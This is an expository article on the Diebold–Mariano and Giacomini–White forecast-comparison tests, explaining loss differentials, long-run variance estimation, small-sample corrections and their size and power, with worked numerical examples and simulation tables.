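# The Diebold–Mariano and Giacomini–White tests of equal predictive ability: how they work and where their size and power fail

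## What the tests compare

The Diebold–Mariano and Giacomini–White tests compare the accuracy of two forecasts of the same quantity. Each uses the records of two forecasting methods over the same period to test whether the gap between their average errors is larger than chance would produce. The tests come from econometrics, where researchers apply them to forecasts of inflation, output and similar series, but they can be applied to other kinds of data.

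*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose the survey's average squared error is 1.80 and the bond market's is 1.92. This difference alone doesn't show that the survey is the better source, because two equally accurate sources will rarely have exactly the same average error. Similarly, two fair coins tossed a hundred times each will show different numbers of heads about 94 times in 100. Whether 0.12 is a large gap depends on how much the two records fluctuate, how long they are, and how closely one period's result resembles the next.

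### Errors, losses and the loss differential

A time series is a quantity observed at regular intervals, such as quarterly inflation. A forecast with horizon h uses information available in period t to predict the value in period t + h. In quarterly data, a forecast of inflation one year ahead has h = 4. The forecast error e is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low.

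A loss function L(e) measures how bad a forecast error e is. The usual choice is squared loss, e², under which an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1. Under absolute loss, |e|, it counts twice as much. Both treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike, which does not suit every user. For example, an electricity supplier caught short of power may lose far more than one with a little to spare. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, list an asymmetric alternative called linex loss, exp(αe) − αe − 1, in which the constant α sets the direction and degree of the asymmetry. With α = 1, the loss is about 4.4 for an error of +2 and about 1.1 for an error of −2.

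The choice of loss function can change which forecast is more accurate. Suppose that over three periods forecast 1 has errors of 0, 0 and 3, while forecast 2 has an error of 1.5 every time. Forecast 1 has the smaller average absolute loss (1 against 1.5), but forecast 2 has the smaller average squared loss (2.25 against 3). Accuracy therefore always depends on the loss function, and the researcher should pick one before looking at the results.

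The loss differential, d_t, is the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2 in period t. In the example, under squared loss, it is −2.25, −2.25 and 6.75. The average is 0.75, and its positive sign favours forecast 2. Taking the difference is useful in practice because forecasters share much of their information, so the same events tend to surprise them all. A jump in oil prices that neither forecaster foresaw raises both losses, and much of the rise cancels in d_t. In Diebold's more formal version, if each loss is the sum of a common component and an individual one, the differential contains only the individual components, even when the common component drifts without limit.

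Equal predictive ability is the hypothesis that the expected value of d_t is zero. (Expected loss can refer either to a model with its true parameter values or to forecasts made with estimated ones, and the two can rank the same pair of models differently.)

### The out-of-sample exercise

For a survey or a market price, a record of forecasts already exists, but for a statistical model the researcher usually has to construct one. A model's fit to its estimation data is a poor guide to how well it will forecast, because a model with many coefficients also fits noise in that sample. Researchers therefore estimate the model on the R observations up to some past date, forecast h steps ahead, then move forward one period and repeat until they have P forecasts with known outcomes. Many authors call this a *pseudo*-out-of-sample exercise, because the "future" is already in the data set.

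With R = 100, P = 50 and h = 4, the exercise runs like this:

```
period:   1 ............ 100 ... 104 ............ 149 ... 153
          |               |       |                |       |
          start of       first   first            last    last
          sample         forecast outcome         forecast outcome
                         made                     made
```

What remains open is which data to use for the coefficients at each step. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, set out three schemes. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the model once, on the first R observations. Under the rolling scheme, the researcher re-estimates it before every forecast on the latest R observations. Under the expanding scheme, which much of the literature calls recursive, each re-estimation uses all the data so far. For the exercise above, the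 estimation samples are:

| Forecast | Made in period | For period | Fixed | Rolling | Expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 104 | 1–100 | 1–100 | 1–100 |
| 2nd | 101 | 105 | 1–100 | 2–101 | 1–101 |
| 50th | 149 | 153 | 1–100 | 50–149 | 1–149 |

The fixed scheme does not re-estimate the coefficients, but its forecasts still use recent data. For example, the forecast made in period 149 uses the values of the predictors in period 149.

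The schemes differ in how they handle estimation error, the gap between estimated and true coefficients. The fixed scheme estimates the coefficients once, so the same estimation error affects all P forecasts. An expanding sample makes the estimates more precise over time if the relationship being estimated is stable. A rolling window of constant length doesn't become more precise, but it drops old data, which helps when the relationship shifts. Several of the tests' failures result from these differences.

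There is no settled rule for dividing a sample between R and P. In *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, Clark and McCracken (2011) describe a trade-off between a larger P, which gives more evidence about accuracy, and a larger R, which gives better estimates and so, most likely, better forecasts. In their 2010 chapter, they found that published ratios of P to R ranged from 0.05 to 10 and that equal splits were fairly common. If R + P is 150, a ratio of 0.05 means about 7 forecasts from a model estimated on about 143 observations, while a ratio of 10 means about 136 forecasts, the first from a model estimated on only 14.

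### Size, power and the uncertainty of an average

The tests start from the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability, which the researcher keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The researcher computes a statistic and rejects the null if the statistic lies beyond a critical value, a threshold conventionally set so that the statistic should cross it only 5% of the time when the null is true. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is roughly the average loss differential divided by an estimate of its standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean. If the estimate is good and the sample is large, the critical values at the 5% level are −1.96 and 1.96.

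The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null. It should equal the nominal 5%, but often does not. A researcher whose test has a size of 15% will find a "winner" between equally good forecasts three times as often as the nominal level implies. Power is how often the test rejects a false null, and so detects a real difference. Power is hard to compare across tests of different size, because a test that rejects too readily also detects more real differences. Many simulation studies therefore report size-corrected power, adjusting the critical values until the test rejects a true null exactly 5% of the time.

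Both size and power depend on getting the standard error right, which is difficult mainly because of autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past values. The textbook formula for the standard error of an average divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations, which assumes the observations are independent. If a high value tends to follow a high value, each new observation partly repeats the last one, and the average is less certain than the formula implies.

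Suppose a series has variance 1 and each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, then 0.125, and so on. Because the variance is 1, these correlations are also the autocovariances, the covariances between values a given distance apart. They add up to 1. The long-run variance is the variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances, so it is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, compared with 1 for an independent series with the same variance. With 100 observations, the standard error of the average is about √(3/100) = 0.17 for the autocorrelated series and √(1/100) = 0.10 for the independent one. The average of 100 of these autocorrelated observations is about as precise as the average of 33 independent ones.

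Suppose the inflation forecasts, with their gap of 0.12, cover 100 quarters, and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the differentials are independent, the standard error is 0.05, the gap is 2.4 standard errors, and the researcher rejects equal accuracy. If they have the autocorrelation just described, the standard error is about 0.087 and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, below the critical value of 1.96. With this autocorrelation and two equally good forecasts, a researcher who used the independent-data formula would reject equal accuracy about a quarter of the time.

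Loss differentials tend to be autocorrelated. When h is greater than 1, successive forecasts overlap. A forecast made in period t for t + 4 cannot reflect news from the four periods after t, and a forecast made one period later for t + 5 cannot reflect news from three of those same periods. Under squared loss, even the best h-step forecast has errors that are correlated up to h − 1 periods apart. Errors from real forecasts can be more persistent than that, especially those from simple benchmarks, as Coroneo and Iacone (2025) point out in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*. One of their examples is a constant forecast of 2% for euro-area inflation, the central bank's target. If inflation stays well above 2% for two years, that forecast is too low throughout.

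In an earlier version of the same study, a 2021 working paper, Coroneo and Iacone simulated this effect on a test. They generated loss differentials as a first-order autoregression, in which each value's deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus a new random shock. For each value of ρ, they drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations and counted rejections at the 5% level. The figures below are for one moderate setting of the variance estimator. Where the null is false, the true mean differential is 1, equal to the standard deviation of the shocks.

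| ρ | Long-run variance | Rejections of a true null (size) | Rejections of a false null (power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.1% | 87.4% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 10.4% | 50.4% |

The long-run variance of such a series is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − ρ)², which gives the second column. Part of the loss of power is unavoidable. With 50 observations, the true standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.57 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.75, so the same mean differential falls from seven standard errors to less than two, and changing the critical value cannot undo this. The rise in size comes from estimating the long-run variance from the same 50 observations, because the estimate tends to be too low when autocorrelation is strong. Because of this rise in size, the 50.4% overstates the power a test of correct size would have.

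For that estimate, the researcher has to choose a bandwidth, M, which controls how many autocovariances to include. A sample of P differentials yields autocovariances at every lag up to P − 1, but those at long lags are computed from only a few pairs and are mostly noise. If M is too small, the estimate leaves out real autocorrelation, and if M is too large, it includes too much noise.

### From forecasts to models to methods

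*Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed tests that allow almost any loss function, including asymmetric ones, and forecast errors that are autocorrelated, correlated across forecasts and not normally distributed. The tests take the forecasts as given and make assumptions only about the loss differential, so the calculation is the same whether the forecasts come from a survey, a betting market, an expert's judgment or a proprietary model.

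Many users, however, wanted to compare models they had estimated themselves, whose forecast errors reflect both estimation error and the ordinary unpredictability of the series. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out the large-sample theory for forecasts that depend on estimated regression parameters. His hypothesis concerns the models at their true parameter values, so estimation error is a nuisance that may require a correction to the standard error. The size of the correction can depend on the estimation scheme and on the ratio P/R.

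Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compare forecasting methods, including the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of estimation window, so their test takes estimation error into account. In a 2003 draft of the paper, they explain how this can change which model a test favours. Suppose a large model is correctly specified and a small one is slightly wrong. West's test will tend to favour the large model, since it forecasts better at the true parameter values. But if there are too few data to estimate its many coefficients precisely, the small model may forecast better in practice, and Giacomini and White's test can favour it. Besides equal average accuracy, researchers can also test their further null hypothesis that nothing known at the time of forecasting, such as the state of the business cycle, would have helped to predict which method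 was about to do better.

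## The Diebold–Mariano statistic, step by step

Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed their statistic in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, four years before a journal published it. West's test and Giacomini and White's test both grew out of this statistic. *Econometrica* had rejected the paper, Diebold recalls, with a quarter-page report expressing bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. Diebold calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple because it only checks whether the mean of an observed series is zero.

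### From an average to a test statistic

Let d̄ be the average of the P loss differentials, and let γ(j) be the autocovariance at lag j, so that γ(0) is the variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including each term with itself. Among P differentials, the P pairings of a term with itself contribute γ(0) each. There are P − j pairs of terms that lie j periods apart, and each counts twice. Dividing the total by P² gives the variance of the average:

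Var(d̄) = (1/P) × [γ(0) + 2 × the sum over j = 1, …, P − 1 of (1 − j/P) γ(j)]

As P grows, 1 − j/P approaches 1 at every fixed lag, and the bracket approaches the long-run variance, σ² = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + …]. The standard error of d̄ is therefore about σ/√P. By the central limit theorem, d̄ is approximately normal around the true mean μ in large samples, so √P(d̄ − μ)/σ is approximately standard normal.

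Under the null hypothesis μ is zero. The researcher doesn't know σ, but can replace it with an estimate σ̂, which leaves the large-sample distribution unchanged as long as σ̂ converges to σ. This gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic:

DM = √P × d̄ / σ̂

At the 5% level, the researcher compares DM with ±1.96, and a large positive value favours forecast 2. The researcher can run the same test in regression software by regressing d_t on a constant alone, with a standard error that allows for autocorrelation.

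### What the central limit theorem needs

Diebold assumes only that the loss differential is covariance stationary, meaning that it has the same mean and the same finite, positive variance in every period, and that its autocovariances depend only on how far apart two periods are. Strictly, this isn't enough. Suppose a single draw from a normal distribution with mean zero sets the differential for every period. The series is covariance stationary, but its average equals that draw however large P is, so it doesn't converge to the mean of zero.

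Dependence between distant periods therefore has to fade. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, add short memory, which means roughly that the autocovariances die out fast enough to have a finite sum. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a paper on software for these tests, require a positive long-run variance and ergodicity, which means that the average of a single series converges to the true mean as the series lengthens.

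This last condition fails if the two forecasts are identical, since every differential is then zero. It also fails if d_t = u_t − u_{t−1}, where the u's are independent shocks, because all but the first and last shocks cancel when the differentials are summed. In that case, √P × d̄ shrinks to zero instead of approaching a normal distribution.

Under squared loss, the differential can have infinite variance even when the forecast errors have finite variance, because its variance depends on the errors' fourth moments. Its mean can also change over time. If a researcher re-estimates a model on an expanding sample, the model's expected loss may fall as the estimates improve. Diebold thinks this effect may be small enough to ignore, but he recommends checking the whole assumption by plotting the differential, looking at its autocorrelations, and testing it for trends and breaks.

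### Why the original estimator stops at h − 1 lags

The natural estimate of γ(j) multiplies deviations from the average that lie j periods apart, adds up the products and divides by P:

γ̂(j) = (1/P) × the sum over t = j + 1, …, P of (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−j} − d̄)

The researcher has to cut off the sum of autocovariances at some lag, because an estimate that used every lag would be exactly zero for any data. The P deviations from the sample mean sum to zero by construction, and the square of that sum, divided by P, equals γ̂(0) plus twice the sum of all the other γ̂(j).

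Diebold and Mariano's stopping point comes from the theory of optimal forecasts. Suppose a series follows y_t = 0.5 y_{t−1} + ε_t, where the shocks ε are independent with variance 1. Two periods ahead, its value is

y_{t+2} = 0.25 y_t + 0.5 ε_{t+1} + ε_{t+2}

Under squared loss, the best forecast of y_{t+2} made in period t is 0.25 y_t, and its error is 0.5 ε_{t+1} + ε_{t+2}. The next forecast has the error 0.5 ε_{t+2} + ε_{t+3}. The two errors share the shock ε_{t+2}, so their covariance is 0.5 and their correlation is 0.4. The error after that is 0.5 ε_{t+3} + ε_{t+4}, which has no shock in common with the first.

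At horizon h, the errors of optimal forecasts made j periods apart share h − j shocks, and errors h or more periods apart share none. If the shocks are independent, the losses h or more periods apart are independent too, so γ(j) is zero from lag h onwards. The original estimator therefore gives full weight to the first h − 1 autocovariances and leaves out the rest:

σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2[γ̂(1) + … + γ̂(h − 1)]

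For one-step forecasts, this is just the sample variance.

The argument for using only h − 1 lags has gaps. Under squared loss, only one forecast is optimal for a given set of information, so if two forecasts use the same information and differ, at least one is not optimal, and its errors may be correlated beyond h − 1 lags. Shin and Schor note that misspecified models and errors in estimated parameters can also cause such correlation. With clustered volatility, large shocks tend to follow large shocks of either sign, so the errors can be uncorrelated while their squares are correlated. Harvey and colleagues note that the estimator then needs more lags.

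### Ten loss differentials

Suppose ten one-step forecasts produce these loss differentials:

1, −1, 2, 0, 3, 1, −2, 2, 1, 3

The ten loss differentials sum to 10, so their average is d̄ = 1. The deviations from the average are 0, −2, 1, −1, 2, 0, −3, 1, 0 and 2. Their squares sum to 24, which gives γ̂(0) = 24/10 = 2.4. With h = 1 this is the whole variance estimate, and the statistic is √10 × 1/√2.4 = 2.04. This is above 1.96, so the researcher rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level in favour of forecast 2.

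If the same ten numbers came from two-step forecasts, the estimator would also include γ̂(1). The products of neighbouring deviations are 0, −2, −1, −2, 0, 0, −3, 0 and 0, which sum to −8, so γ̂(1) = −8/10 = −0.8. The variance estimate falls to 2.4 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the statistic rises to √10/√0.8 = 3.54.

The rejection now looks much stronger, but the reason for it is weak. The estimated correlation between neighbouring differentials is −0.8/2.4 = −0.33, and with ten independent observations the estimate would typically, by chance, miss zero by about 0.32. A negative value is also suspicious under squared loss. If the two forecasts' errors are normal, have mean zero and are unrelated to each other, each autocovariance of the differential is twice the sum of the two errors' squared autocovariances at that lag, so it can't be negative.

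### The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction

The original test rejects too often in small samples, even when the loss differentials are independent and normally distributed. With ten such differentials, mean zero and h = 1, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is √(10/9) times the textbook t statistic, which has a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The Diebold–Mariano statistic therefore falls outside ±1.96 about 9.6% of the time, almost twice the nominal 5%. With 50 differentials, the figure is about 5.8%.

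In *Testing the Equality of Prediction Mean Squared Errors* (1997), Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two changes. The first multiplies the statistic by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

The factor corrects a bias that arises because the researcher measures deviations from d̄ rather than from the unknown true mean. For independent differentials, the bias can be worked out exactly. The deviations sum to zero, so any two of them are negatively correlated, and their product has an expected value of −γ(0)/P. The expected value of γ̂(0) is then γ(0)(1 − 1/P), and that of γ̂(j) is −γ(0)(P − j)/P², although the true autocovariance is zero. With h − 1 lags included, the expected value of σ̂² is γ(0) times the expression under the square root. For ten differentials and h = 2, that expression is 0.72, so the variance estimate is 28% too low on average. Multiplying the statistic by √0.72 offsets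 this bias.

The second change replaces the normal critical values with those of the t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten forecasts, the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.26. The two changes have these effects on the ten differentials:

| h | Variance estimate | Original statistic | Correction factor | Corrected statistic | Reject at 5% (threshold 2.26)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
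| 1 | 2.4 | 2.04 | 0.95 | 1.94 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.54 | 0.85 | 3.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.54 | 0.75 | 2.65 | Yes |

The correction reverses the decision for one-step forecasts, but it matters less in longer records. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasters' estimates of US output growth in the current quarter with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic is 2.79 and the corrected one is 2.76.

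The proof behind the correction covers few of the cases where it is used. When h = 1, the corrected statistic is the textbook t statistic, and the t critical values are exact if the differentials are independent and normal. But differences of squared errors are usually not normal. When h is greater than 1 and the differentials are autocorrelated, the formula for the bias is only an approximation, and no theorem gives the corrected statistic a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, because the estimated autocovariances add noise that this distribution doesn't allow for. The support for longer horizons comes from simulations by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, in which the changes reduced over-rejection even when the differentials were weakly autocorrelated.

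Simulations by Harvey and colleagues, with a design in line with both the 1995 and the 1997 papers, put numbers on this. In each of 10,000 samples, they drew two independent series of normal forecast errors with equal variance, so that the null hypothesis was true under squared loss. They then applied the corrected test at a nominal level of 10%. For one-step forecasts, its size was 8.5% with 8 forecasts, 9.1% with 16 and 10.3% with 64. For two-step forecasts whose errors were in fact independent, it was 13.0% with 16 forecasts and 10.9% with 64. At six steps it was still 14.8% with 64 forecasts. (For these multi-step figures, they counted a sample as a non-rejection if its variance estimate was negative.)

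### When the variance estimate turns negative

A true long-run variance can't be negative, because it is the limit of P times the variance of an average. The original estimate can be. Suppose the ten differentials came from four-step forecasts. The second autocovariance, γ̂(2), is 0 and the third, γ̂(3), is −0.5, so

σ̂² = 2.4 + 2 × (−0.8 + 0 − 0.5) = −0.2

The statistic requires the square root of this number, so it doesn't exist.

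These ten numbers are not unusual. The estimate over all lags is always zero, so the autocovariances at lags 1 to P − 1 always sum to −γ̂(0)/2, which here is −1.2. An estimate that stops at an earlier lag includes only some of these terms, at full weight, and can be negative. This is more likely at longer horizons, because the downward bias grows and each extra lag adds noise. For ten independent differentials, the expected estimate is 90% of the true variance at h = 1, 72% at h = 2 and 42% at h = 4.

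Diebold and Mariano knew of the possibility in 1995 but expected it to be rare. Their simulations went no further than two steps ahead. Harvey and colleagues counted negative estimates at horizons of up to six steps. When the null hypothesis was true and the errors had no autocorrelation, the frequencies were:

| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
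| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 17.5% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Autocorrelated errors make negative variance estimates less common, because positive autocovariances raise the estimate. With strong autocorrelation modelled on US inflation forecasts, the share of negative estimates for 16 six-step-ahead forecasts falls from 21.7% to 12.1%. The share changes little when the null is false or when the forecasts come from estimated models.

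Researchers do work with samples this small. Harvey and colleagues list four studies, published between 2008 and 2014, that applied the test to fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more periods. Two other studies reported negative variance estimates, with 18 and 24 forecasts. Harvey and colleagues also simulated errors modelled on published forecasts of euro-area inflation to see how common the problem would be in practice. Negative estimates were very rare with 29 forecasts four quarters ahead, but appeared in about 15% of samples with 25 forecasts eight quarters ahead and in about a third with 21 forecasts twelve quarters ahead.

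When the variance estimate is negative, the choice of how to handle it can decide the test's result. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating the estimate as zero, reasoning that the true variance must be very small. The statistic is then infinite, and a two-sided test always rejects. A cautious researcher could instead treat the estimate as a failed measurement and not reject. Other options are to drop the autocovariances and use γ̂(0) alone, with the correction for h = 1, or to switch to the Bartlett estimator, which gives the autocovariances declining weights and can't be negative. Harvey and colleagues compared these options with a test that Coroneo and Iacone had proposed. That test has its own critical values and replaces the original variance estimator in every sample, not only when the estimate is negative. Its estimator is a weighted periodogram, an average of the squared strengths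 of the slowest cycles in the data.

The table shows the result of each option for the ten differentials at h = 4, followed by the simulated size and size-corrected power for 16 forecasts at a six-step horizon. In each pair, the first number is for errors without autocorrelation and the second is for errors with strong autocorrelation. In the power simulations, one forecast's error variance is seven times the other's.

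| Response to a negative estimate | Ten differentials, 5% level | Size, nominal 10% | Size-corrected power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as zero | Reject | 34.0% / 27.7% | not available |
| Don't reject | Don't reject | 12.3% / 15.6% | 44.1% / 22.5% |
| Use γ̂(0) alone | 1.94 against 2.26: don't reject | 14.5% / 20.8% | 54.5% / 23.0% |
| Switch to declining weights | 3.24 against 2.26: reject | 19.6% / 21.8% | 50.6% / 22.7% |
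| Weighted periodogram throughout | 2.02 against 2.78: don't reject | 9.2% / 11.8% | 63.2% / 28.8% |

Diebold and Mariano's suggestion to reject when the variance estimate is negative produces false rejections about three times as often as it should. With eight forecasts and no autocorrelation, the false rejection rate is 46.9%, and negative estimates account for 42.2 percentage points of that. Changing the critical value cannot fix this, because the statistic is treated as infinite in these cases and exceeds any threshold, so there is no size-corrected power to report. Not rejecting keeps the size closer to 10% but gives up power in the samples where the estimate is negative.

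The same problem casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence for the 1997 correction. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold simulated small samples and long horizons where negative estimates are common. Harvey and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 1997 paper, later reported that those simulations handled the negative estimates incorrectly, so the 1997 results for these cases are a poor guide to how often the corrected test rejects.

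For one-step forecasts, where the variance estimate is a sample variance and can't be negative, Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected Diebold–Mariano test. With 16 forecasts, its size-corrected power was 82.0%, against 65.5% for the weighted periodogram test. For longer horizons they recommend the periodogram test or, as a simpler fallback, the corrected test with no rejection when the variance estimate is negative. In the hardest case in the table, with 16 six-step forecasts and strongly autocorrelated errors, even the periodogram test misses a sevenfold difference in error variance about 71% of the time.

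## Estimating the long-run variance: bandwidths, critical values and over-rejection

The original Diebold–Mariano estimator ignores dependence beyond h − 1 lags, which can make the test reject too often. Adding lags captures more of this dependence but makes the estimate noisier, and the usual critical values of ±1.96 don't account for that noise. The main fixes combine an estimator that captures longer dependence with larger critical values that allow for its noise.

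### Bias and noise in the variance estimate

The most common alternative to the original estimator is the Bartlett estimator, which many econometricians call the Newey–West estimator:

σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 × the sum over j = 1, …, M − 1 of (1 − j/M) γ̂(j)

With M = 4, the first three autocovariances get weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the rest get zero. With M = 1, only the sample variance is left. Econometricians call a weighting scheme like this a kernel.

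The declining weights keep the estimate from turning negative. If we slide a window of M consecutive periods along the sample, letting it overhang both ends, and add up the deviations from d̄ inside each window, two periods that lie j < M apart share a window M − j times. The Bartlett estimate is therefore the sum of the squared window totals divided by PM, which cannot be negative. For the ten loss differentials in the previous section, treated as coming from four-step forecasts, the original estimate was −0.2, while the Bartlett estimate with M = 4 is 0.95.

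The weights also shrink autocovariances that are real. The autocorrelated series in the first section's example has a long-run variance of 3, but even in a very long record the Bartlett estimate averages only 2.06 with M = 4 and 2.67 with M = 12.

A larger M makes the estimate noisier. John Tukey measured this noise as the number of independent squared normal draws whose average would be equally uncertain. For the Bartlett estimator, that number is about 1.5P/M. With 75 differentials, it is about 28 for M = 4 and 9 for M = 12, so the estimate is typically off by about 27% and 46%, respectively.

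Several rules of thumb set M from the number of forecasts:

| Source of the rule | Formula for M | P = 40 | P = 75 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 0.75 × P^(1/3), rounded up | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Newey and West (1994) | 4 × (P/100)^(2/9), rounded up | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Coroneo and Iacone (2020) | √P, rounded down | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| Lazarus and colleagues (2018) | 1.3 × √P, rounded up | 9 | 12 | 42 |

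The textbook rule is designed to minimize the mean squared error of the variance estimate, assuming mild autocorrelation with a coefficient of 0.25. The online appendix to Coroneo and Iacone (2020), *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, explains why this goal suits estimating the variance but not testing. A researcher can widen the critical values to allow for noise in the estimate, because the amount of noise depends only on known quantities such as M and P. Allowing for bias would require knowing the autocorrelation that the estimate missed. A test should therefore use a larger M, which reduces bias but adds noise.

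### Critical values that allow for the noise

The normal critical values come from an idealised limit in which M/P shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the noise in the variance estimate disappears. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead held the ratio b = M/P constant. The variance estimate then stays random however large the sample is, and the statistic approaches a distribution that depends only on b and the kernel. This is the "fixed-b" form of fixed-smoothing asymptotics. For the Bartlett estimator and a two-sided 5% test, their formula for the critical value is:

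q(b) = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

The critical value equals the standard normal one when b = M/P is 0. It rises to 2.44 when P = 75 and M = 12 (b = 0.16), and to 4.81 when M equals P.

These critical values also correct for measuring deviations from d̄ instead of the true mean, which in large samples multiplies the Bartlett estimate by 1 − b + b²/3 on average, a reduction of about 15% at b = 0.16. The critical values don't correct for the autocovariances that the weights shrink or leave out, so the fixed-b test still needs a fairly large M.

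Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, a study of tests that are robust to autocorrelation and changing variance, recommend another estimator whose critical values are in any statistics textbook. The equal-weighted cosine estimator multiplies the differentials by B slow cosine waves and averages the squared results:

λ̂_j = √(2/P) × the sum over t = 1, …, P of d_t cos[πj(t − ½)/P]

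σ̂² = (λ̂_1² + … + λ̂_B²)/B

The first wave falls from about 1 at the start of the sample to about −1 at the end, so λ̂_1 is large when early differentials differ from late ones. The values of each wave sum to zero, so the mean of d_t has no effect on λ̂_j. In large samples each λ̂_j is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance equal to the long-run variance, and is independent of d̄ and of the other λ̂'s. The test statistic √P × d̄/σ̂ is then a normal variable divided by the square root of an average of B squared normal variables, so it has a t distribution with B degrees of freedom (t(B)).

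A larger B reduces the noise but adds bias, because it brings in faster waves, which reflect short-run movements more than long-run ones. Lazarus and colleagues recommend B = 0.4 × P^(2/3), rounded down, which is 4 for 40 forecasts and 7 for 75. The announcement *New package on SSC* describes harreg, a Stata add-on that uses this estimator by default.

The weighted periodogram from the previous section, which Coroneo and Iacone compute with the Daniell kernel, is a close relative. It uses sine and cosine waves that complete 1, 2, …, m full cycles over the sample. If C_j and S_j are the sums of the differentials multiplied by the jth cosine and sine wave,

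σ̂² = (1/m) × the sum over j = 1, …, m of (C_j² + S_j²)/P

Each of the m cycles contributes two squared normal variables, so the statistic has a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to P^(1/3), rounded down. With 40 forecasts, m is 3 and the critical value, from t(6), is 2.45. Sun found theoretically in 2013 that tests of this family improve on normal critical values about as much as fixed-b tests do, and *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) builds on that result.

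### The block-means test

A researcher can also avoid estimating autocovariances. To run the test in Ibragimov and Müller's *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, the researcher splits the sample into q consecutive blocks, averages the loss differential in each block, and applies an ordinary t test to the q averages. The statistic is √q × m̄/s, with q − 1 degrees of freedom, where m̄ is the mean of the block averages and s is their standard deviation.

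Cutting the ten differentials from the previous section into five pairs gives block averages of 0, 1, 2, 0 and 2. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the statistic is √5 = 2.24. The critical value of t(4) is 2.78, so the researcher does not reject. With two blocks of five, both averages happen to be 1 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, which shows that two blocks give little information about the variance.

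The test assumes that the block averages are roughly normal and independent, but their variances may differ. Ibragimov and Müller rely on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely, which states that a two-sided t test at the 5% level rejects a true null at most 5% of the time when the observations are independent and normal, even if their variances are unequal. Some correlation between blocks has a limited effect on the test's size. With four blocks of equal variance, the correlation between neighbouring blocks has to exceed 0.18 before the size passes 7.5%.

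Using fewer blocks makes the independence assumption more plausible but reduces power. Compared with a test that uses the true variance, the largest loss of power is 32 percentage points with 4 blocks, 13 with 8 and 5.8 with 16.

The tolerance for unequal variances is an advantage over the fixed-b test, whose critical values are no longer right if the volatility of the loss differential changes during the sample. Simulations in *The Fixed-b Limiting Distribution and the ERP of HAR Tests Under Nonstationarity* (2021) show that fixed-b tests on non-stationary data can reject a true null far too rarely, and that their power can fall as the true difference grows. This happens because the estimate includes many lagged autocovariances, which inflate it. Coroneo and Iacone's assumptions allow the data to vary considerably over time, but their proof relies on a limit in which the variance of the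 running sum of differentials grows in proportion to time, and a lasting shift in volatility breaks that condition.

### Changing the bandwidth, the critical value or both

Coroneo and Iacone's simulations separate the effect of the bandwidth from that of the critical value. They drew pairs of normal forecast errors with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, made each series autocorrelated over up to five lags, and tested the true null of equal squared loss at the 5% level in 10,000 samples. The original estimator had the right number of lags, and they counted its negative variance estimates as rejections. The table gives the size for the longest dependence they tried, which corresponds to six-step forecasts:

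| Variance estimator | P = 40, normal | P = 40, fixed-smoothing | P = 120, normal | P = 120, fixed-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.3% | – | 8.5% | – |
| Bartlett, M = 3 or 4 | 15.3% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Bartlett, M = 6 or 10 | 13.3% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| Bartlett, M = P | – | 5.6% | – | 5.5% |
| Periodogram, m = 3 or 4 | 9.8% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Periodogram, m = 6 or 10 | 11.2% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 5.7% |

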